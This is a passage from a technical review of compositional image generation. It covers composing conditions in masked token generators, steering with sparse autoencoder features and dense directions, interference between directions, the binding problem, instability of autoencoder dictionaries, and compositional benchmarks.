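This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, with log-probabilities in place of noise predictions and one term for each condition. A negative weight steers the generator away from a condition. In the following made-up example, the generator chooses the token just above a person's head. The symbols have names here only to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

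| Symbol | No condition | "King" | "Crown" | King and crown | King, not crown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Hair | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.740 |
| Sky | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.231 |

For "king and crown", gold gets 0.10 × (0.50/0.10) × (0.80/0.10) = 4 before the column is scaled to sum to 1. For "king, not crown", a weight of −1 inverts the last ratio, giving 0.0625. The researchers applied this to aMUSEd, a public text-to-image model, and got a king without a crown where the plain prompt had failed. They picked each published image from three attempts.

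The main experiments used three datasets. Two contain simple rendered objects, with conditions that specify an object's coordinates or a relation between objects. The third contains faces, with conditions for smiling, gender and glasses. A picture counted as an error if a classifier found any condition unmet. The table compares the method with composed GLIDE, an earlier method that combines the predictions of a continuous diffusion model.

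| Conditions | Method | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Composed tokens | 0.70% | 1.82% | 4.96% |
| | Composed GLIDE | 13.58% | 40.80% | 68.64% |
| Relations | Composed tokens | 21.84% | 56.94% | 85.70% |
| | Composed GLIDE | 39.60% | 78.16% | 97.20% |
| Faces | Composed tokens | 0.22% | 0.62% | 0.82% |
| | Composed GLIDE | 0.74% | 7.32% | 31.14% |

The method combined positions and facial attributes very well. Its errors across the nine settings were on average 63.4 percent lower than those of the best earlier method, but the reduction ranged from almost nothing for one relation to about 96 percent for three facial attributes. With three conditions, it took 2.11 seconds per picture, compared with 4.92 for composed GLIDE.

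Composition clearly fails for relations, and errors on single relations explain only part of the failure. If each relation failed independently 21.84 percent of the time, at least one of three would fail in about 52 percent of pictures (1 − 0.7816³). The measured rate was 85.70 percent, so the conditions interfered with one another. Multiplying the predictions does not make the relations refer to the same objects, which is a form of the binding problem.

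Improving accuracy sometimes made the images less realistic. With three conditions, composed GLIDE had a better FID on all three datasets, including 16.95 against 33.80 for faces. Stirling and colleagues note that higher weights make the requested properties more pronounced but can worsen FID, and that they have no principled way to choose the weights.

The formula assumes that the conditions are independent once x is known. This is a safe assumption for a finished picture that shows whether each condition holds, but the generator multiplies predictions while most of the picture is still masked. If most people with glasses in the training data were men, for example, glasses and gender would be correlated in an unfinished face, and multiplying the predictions would count some of the same evidence twice.

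These figures mostly measure whether the method can satisfy several conditions at once, not whether it can create unseen combinations. The training pictures of positioned objects contain up to five objects, so pictures with two or three are within the range seen in training. Stirling and colleagues also show pictures with six to eight objects, which go beyond the training data, but they give no error rate for them. The two methods in the table differ in architecture and training as well as in their use of tokens, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of discreteness.

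### A controlled comparison

The most direct test of that effect favors continuous generators. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay et al., 2025) compares four transformers that differ in a few design choices. MaskGIT predicts discrete tokens for masked positions. GIVT and MAR predict continuous values for masked positions, GIVT with a mixture of Gaussians and MAR with a small diffusion process for each token. DiT is an ordinary diffusion transformer without masking.

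The researchers trained the models on some combinations of properties and withheld others. In one experiment with faces, the properties were gender, hair color and smiling, and the training data included only four of the eight combinations. Some withheld combinations differed from every training combination in at least two properties. The researchers checked the generated pictures with classifiers trained on all the combinations, and counted a picture as correct only if every property was right.

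Replacing MaskGIT's discrete predictions with continuous ones, as GIVT does, gave the largest improvement on simple colored shapes. Moving from GIVT to MAR helped much less, so neither masking nor the lack of diffusion explains MaskGIT's poor results. DiT ended up composing about equally well whether its tokenizer had learned with discrete or continuous tokens. MaskGIT recovered some of the lost ability when it was given an additional, continuous training goal of predicting its own internal activations for hidden parts of the picture.

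The pattern also appeared in driving videos with withheld combinations of time of day and turning direction. The continuous model matched the intended combination 161 and 207 percent more often than the discrete one, although both models had modest accuracy.

These results are consistent with the success of composed token prediction. Farid and colleagues give the network a new combination of conditions in one pass, whereas Stirling and colleagues give it one condition per pass and combine the predictions outside the network. A discrete generator may therefore handle familiar conditions well separately but fail when it has to combine them itself.

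Discrete Latent Codes uses two models. The first predicts a code made of discrete symbols, as MaskGIT does, so it may handle new combinations less well. The second is a diffusion transformer that generates the image from the code, and it is continuous, like the models that composed well in the comparison. Mixing the codes of two real images bypasses the first model.

Farid and colleagues also varied the information they gave DiT. Composition became less reliable when they reduced exact values, such as a hue, to two categories. It usually failed when they left out each property at random in 10 percent of training examples, even though they supplied every property at test time. A code of 512 tokens describes a picture in far more detail than a short caption or two categories per property. That detail may help a generator compose, but a continuous embedding can also provide it.

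## Where does composition break down?

A combination may fail because of the directions added, the dictionary that supplied them, or the generator itself, which may be unable to produce the combination by any method. Each cause has its own mechanism, and some have remedies.

### Overlapping directions

Take two decoder directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 between them, and add each at strength 10. The dot product of the total push with f₁ shows how strongly the first concept registers:

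10 + 10 × 0.5 = 15

The second concept also registers 15, so both are 50% stronger than intended. The total push has length √(10² + 10² + 2 × 10 × 10 × 0.5) = √300, or about 17.3. It would have been 14.1 if the two concepts' directions were at right angles.

Much smaller overlaps matter when there are many directions. Suppose someone adds twenty directions at strength 10, and every pair has a cosine of 0.05, which is an angle of about 87 degrees. Each concept then registers

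10 + 19 × 10 × 0.05 = 19.5

or nearly twice the intended amount. A twenty-first direction with the same small overlap, which nobody added, registers 20 × 10 × 0.05 = 10. That is as strong as a deliberate edit, so a sum of twenty concepts could bring in one that nobody asked for.

The example assumes that every cosine is positive. If the signs were random, the 19 contributions to each concept would mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 2 instead of 9.5. The contributions therefore add up to a large total only when the directions have something in common, as those for related concepts probably do.

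A correction is easy to compute. If G is the table of cosines between the directions and r lists the amounts that each concept should register, the right strengths s solve

G s = r

For the two directions above, this gives a strength of 6.67 each instead of 10, and for the twenty it gives 5.13. But this corrects only for the geometry of the directions. The generator's later layers may not respond in proportion to these dot products, so the image produced from a corrected sum can still look wrong.

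### Suppressing seven concepts at once

*SHIFT*, which suppresses seven kinds of unsafe content together, reports measurements of overlap. It steers diffusion transformers trained with flow matching, using dense vectors instead of SAE features. The researchers computed each category's direction from 135 pairs of prompts, such as "a girl on a beach" with and without the category's name at the end.

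For six of the categories, the directions had an average cosine of 0.886. *SHIFT* concludes that adding them moves the activation along essentially one shared axis. This helps when the aim is to suppress everything unsafe, because each push reinforces the others, but it would make it much harder to suppress one category and leave another alone. At this cosine, the equation above gives strengths of about 46.5 and −41.2 for moving one concept by 10 and the other by 0, and the net push has length 21.6.

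The weighting by similarity described earlier gives each concept its own gate. The full strength for a concept is

α = γ · η · c

Here γ is a fixed base strength, and η rises with a small classifier's confidence that the concept is present in the current activations. The gate c is the similarity weight, which ranges from zero to a cap of 0.15 for FLUX.1. Without the cap, removing nudity sometimes removed the whole person. The method also rescales each edited vector to its original length, which prevents one cause of out-of-distribution activations.

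The gate was fully closed for 36.8 percent of all prompt-category pairs. The median strength was 4.91 and the 95th percentile was 33.32, so one or two directions usually dominated the sum. The table shows the percentage of pictures from FLUX.1 Schnell that automated classifiers flagged. EraseAnything fine-tunes the generator.

| Category | No steering | EraseAnything | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 33.8 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
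| Harassment | 32.4 | 26.0 | 8.3 |
| Violence | 36.0 | 29.5 | 7.7 |
| Self-harm | 41.5 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Sexual | 50.7 | 41.6 | 20.8 |
| Shocking | 47.9 | 40.0 | 15.5 |
| Illegal activity | 34.4 | 30.5 | 12.3 |

The same directions also lowered the overall rate on FLUX.1 Dev, from 38.4 to 15.4 percent. They made pictures match everyday captions somewhat less closely. CLIP similarity between the two, multiplied by 100, fell from 31.59 to 30.75 on Schnell and from 30.91 to 28.58 on Dev.

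Prompts that involve several categories did not suffer most, as they should have if the directions interfered with one another. At a slightly higher strength, the share of pictures flagged by one classifier fell from 27.4 to 4.2 percent for the 379 prompts with two or more categories, and from 23.5 to 5.8 percent for the 4,324 prompts with one. This is an easy case, though, because of the shared axis. The multi-concept tables also omit an ungated sum, so the benefit of gating there is unmeasured.

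### Which color belongs to which object

Even perfectly separate directions cannot solve the binding problem if they apply to the whole picture, because both ways of pairing red and blue with a cube and a sphere give the same sum:

v(red) + v(blue) + v(cube) + v(sphere)

Dividing the picture into positions restores the difference:

| Intended picture | Left half | Right half | Sum over both halves |
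|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | red + cube | blue + sphere | red + blue + cube + sphere |
| Blue cube, red sphere | blue + cube | red + sphere | red + blue + cube + sphere |

Composition can break down when a feature meant for one object affects another, as when adding redness to a cube also reddens a nearby sphere. When someone adds features by hand, a mask can limit them to the cube's region. An SAE inside the denoising network can keep features separate by giving each position its own coefficients, and SAEdit does something similar in the text encoder by editing the vector for one word. These methods only reduce the problem, because attention in later layers can still carry redness from the cube to the sphere.

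SHIFT does not use a mask to confine its edits, so suppressing a small object also changes the rest of the picture. The researchers tried to suppress glasses, hats and smiles, which appeared in an average of 85 percent of the original pictures. At the highest strength, the item remained in 49 percent of pictures, and the LPIPS distance outside its region reached 0.535. At the lowest strength, that distance was 0.273, but the item remained in nearly 80 percent.

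Masks can also arrange objects. Placing the cube's features on the left and the sphere's on the right specifies that the cube is left of the sphere. But most relations need more than coordinates. For the prompt "a dog chasing a cat", a "dog" feature in one region and a "cat" feature in another would fit a cat chasing a dog equally well. Adding a "chasing" feature to both regions doesn't help, because it doesn't specify which animal is in front. The dictionary would need separate features for the chaser and the chased, and the two animals' poses would still have to match. Objects that share positions are harder still. If a cube sits inside a glass sphere, the features for both belong at the same positions, so it is again unclear which color belongs to which object.

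Another remedy is to treat each pairing of style and object as a separate concept, as *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* does. The researchers tested their method, SAEParate, by removing individual pairings on UnlearnCanvas. Style consistency measures how well the method preserves pictures that share only the style with the removed pairing, and object consistency does the same for pictures that share only the object.

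| Method | Pairing removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated pairings preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

The two older methods fail as the set problem predicts. SAeUron mostly loses the style and SAEmnesia mostly loses the object, as if each had removed that one element everywhere instead of removing the pairing. But SAEmnesia was not designed for this task, and the researchers had to adapt it. SAEParate's results are strong evidence that training can separate pairings, but the training needs labels for those pairings and does not provide a way to build a new one from its parts.

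### Features that split or absorb one another

Composition also assumes that one concept corresponds to one feature. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this in SAEs for the Gemma language models, using features that detect a word's first letter. The researchers trained simple classifiers on one feature, then on two, and so on. Adding the second feature sharply improved the classifier for the letter L, which indicates a split, but made little difference for N.

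Absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a general feature does not activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a "starts with L" feature may be inactive on the word "lion" when the dictionary also has a feature for "lion". Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates of absorption.

Sparse training encourages this. Suppose a picture of a dog needs one feature for "dog" and another for "fur". If the decoder direction for "dog" already includes fur, the SAE can rebuild the same activation with one active feature instead of two. "Fur" then remains active on cats and rugs but is silent on dogs. Anyone who composes with these features will get odd results:

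- Setting "fur" to zero shaves the cats but leaves the dogs unchanged.
- Adding "dog" and "fur" together adds the fur twice.
- Adding "dog" and "scales" produces an animal with both fur and scales.

This example is hypothetical, but the mechanism depends only on the training goal, so it should apply to image generators too. Cassano and colleagues designed SAEmnesia partly to overcome splitting. The SAEParate paper acknowledges that its method inherits both faults.

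Concepts that always occur together, like the knights and horses mentioned earlier, also limit composition. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training for reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them.

### Why an index has no meaning outside its dictionary

A feature's index is arbitrary, even when the feature is real. Shuffling the features of an SAE, while keeping each encoder row paired with its decoder column, changes their indices but not the function the SAE computes. A recipe such as "add features 12 and 507" therefore only works with the dictionary it came from.

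A more serious problem is that a second dictionary may not contain the same features, even under different numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. An algorithm then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the paired directions as similar as possible. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

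Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model can learn different features. In one comparison, only 42 percent of the features were shared, and for a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a feature's absence from one SAE does not prove that the image generator or language model lacks the concept.

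The cosine threshold of 0.7 is also loose for intervention. At that cosine, moving an activation 10 units along the matched feature's direction moves it 7 units along the original direction and about 7.1 units perpendicular to it. Two features can therefore count as the same and still have noticeably different side effects.

Later work is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and checked how often each feature's decoder direction reappeared. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75 percent. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the model and the matching rule differed.

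The unstable features were active less often and contributed less to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate. As a group, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. The runs seem to describe that space with different axes, as two people might when mapping the same flat field. An edit may therefore be possible in the dictionaries from two runs but take one feature in the first and a mixture of several in the second.

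Gerasimov and colleagues used this to build more stable dictionaries. They pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

More training data also helps, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well before it has enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the larger run's, but only 2 percent of the features matched strictly, compared with 29 percent at 50 million. They also prove that the dictionaries converge with enough data if certain conditions hold. One condition is that the best solution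 is unique apart from the order of its features, which isn't guaranteed for a real network.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a model that processes images and text, with a new seed, and more than 99.5 percent of the features had their closest match at the same index. This doesn't show that independent training would find the same features, because the two runs probably began from a common dictionary. Independent random starts would be unlikely to produce the same numbering, and the method compares each feature with the one at the same index in a base dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026) also attributes the reported stability of another SAE design to shared starting weights. A common starting point is still useful for keeping indices comparable.

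### What generators get wrong without any features

A perfect dictionary would not help if the generator could not draw the combination. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) described this problem in composed GLIDE, the method from the previous section that did worse than composed tokens.

The researchers observed three kinds of failure. Sometimes the generator lacked a concept, such as "person", because its developers had trained it to avoid depicting people. Sometimes it attached an attribute to the wrong thing, drawing a red bear for "a bear in a red forest". And sometimes it had both concepts but could not merge them, such as in an object meant to have a dog's fur and a sofa's shape. This last kind was most common when both objects belonged in the center of the picture.

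The independence calculation from the previous section, applied to composed GLIDE's accuracy, gives an estimate of how much of the failure comes from combining.

| Conditions | One, measured | Three, if independent | Three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 86.4% | 64.5% | 31.4% |
| Relations | 60.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |

The generator's errors on single relations would by themselves produce a failure rate of 78 percent, and combining relations raised it to 97 percent. About half of the failures for positions appeared only when Liu and colleagues combined the conditions.

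Generators have improved greatly since then, and the tests have lagged behind. GenEval checks pictures for the right objects, counts, colors and positions. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey from April, the best models scored only 0.61 when the benchmark appeared in 2023. By May 2026, *EPIC* (2026) described it as largely saturated. The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 pictures that GenEval's evaluator had marked as wrong, and it judged 190 correct. That audit covered only the supposed failures, so it would have missed any wrong pictures that had passed. Still, a low GenEval score is now weak evidence that a generator has failed.

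GenEval2 is a harder replacement for GenEval. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes it as having 800 prompts, 100 at each of eight levels of complexity. Another current benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, tests attributes, relations and counts separately. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) links that benchmark's categories to specific failures, including attributes leaking from one object to another and objects fusing together.

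According to the survey, counts and exact positions remain the weakest areas even for leading generators. *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026) tested image generators by having them draw their answers to questions about space. GPT Image 2 was right in 53.8 percent of 470 cases and Nano Banana 2 in 48.5 percent. Across all the systems tested, 36.1 percent of 440 answers to counting questions were right. A generator may draw competently but misunderstand the question, so these figures do not measure how often generators fail to follow a prompt.

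*Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (November 2026) still lists missing objects, wrong attributes, unreliable counts and broken relations as problems for strong generators. Several of the remedies it reviews supply structure that a sum of features lacks. For example, GLIGEN takes a box for each object, and LayoutGPT uses a language model to plan the boxes. Boxes, like masks, specify where each object goes, but they don't by themselves specify relations between objects, such as who is chasing whom.

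### Separating bad features from a limited generator

The most useful experiment is the comparison that Xu and colleagues made for single attributes, between a new prompt, a dense direction and a feature from the dictionary. The pattern of successes and failures points to the source of the problem:

| New prompt | Dense direction | Features | Most likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fail | The generator |
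| Works | Fails | Fail | The layer, mask or strength |
| Works | Works | Fail | The dictionary or the choice of features |
| Fails | Either | Work | None: the features add something that the prompt could not |

The averages from that comparison let us separate the loss caused by the features from the loss caused by the place and form of the intervention. On SANA-Sprint, the dense direction did as well as a new prompt, so nearly all the loss came from the features. On Nitro, the place and form of the intervention lowered similarity to the target by 0.0074, and the features lowered it by a further 0.0091. The intervention's share is probably an underestimate, because the dense direction was scored at the best of ten strengths and the prompt had no similar selection.

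The same comparison would work for pairs of concepts. If two dense directions each work alone but fail together, the dictionary cannot be the cause, so it must be either the later layers or overlap between the directions. If recomputing the strengths with G s = r makes the missing concept appear, overlap was the cause. Repeating the experiment with a second dictionary, trained from a new seed, would show whether a failure is specific to one set of features.

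An experimenter can test binding by using masks to apply the red feature to a cube and the blue feature to a sphere, then swapping the masks. If the colors follow the masks in both images, the generator can bind colors to objects when given their positions. If an object keeps its usual color under both masks, as a strawberry might stay red, the generator's learned associations are overriding the edit. An ordinary prompt for a blue strawberry would show whether the generator can draw one at all.
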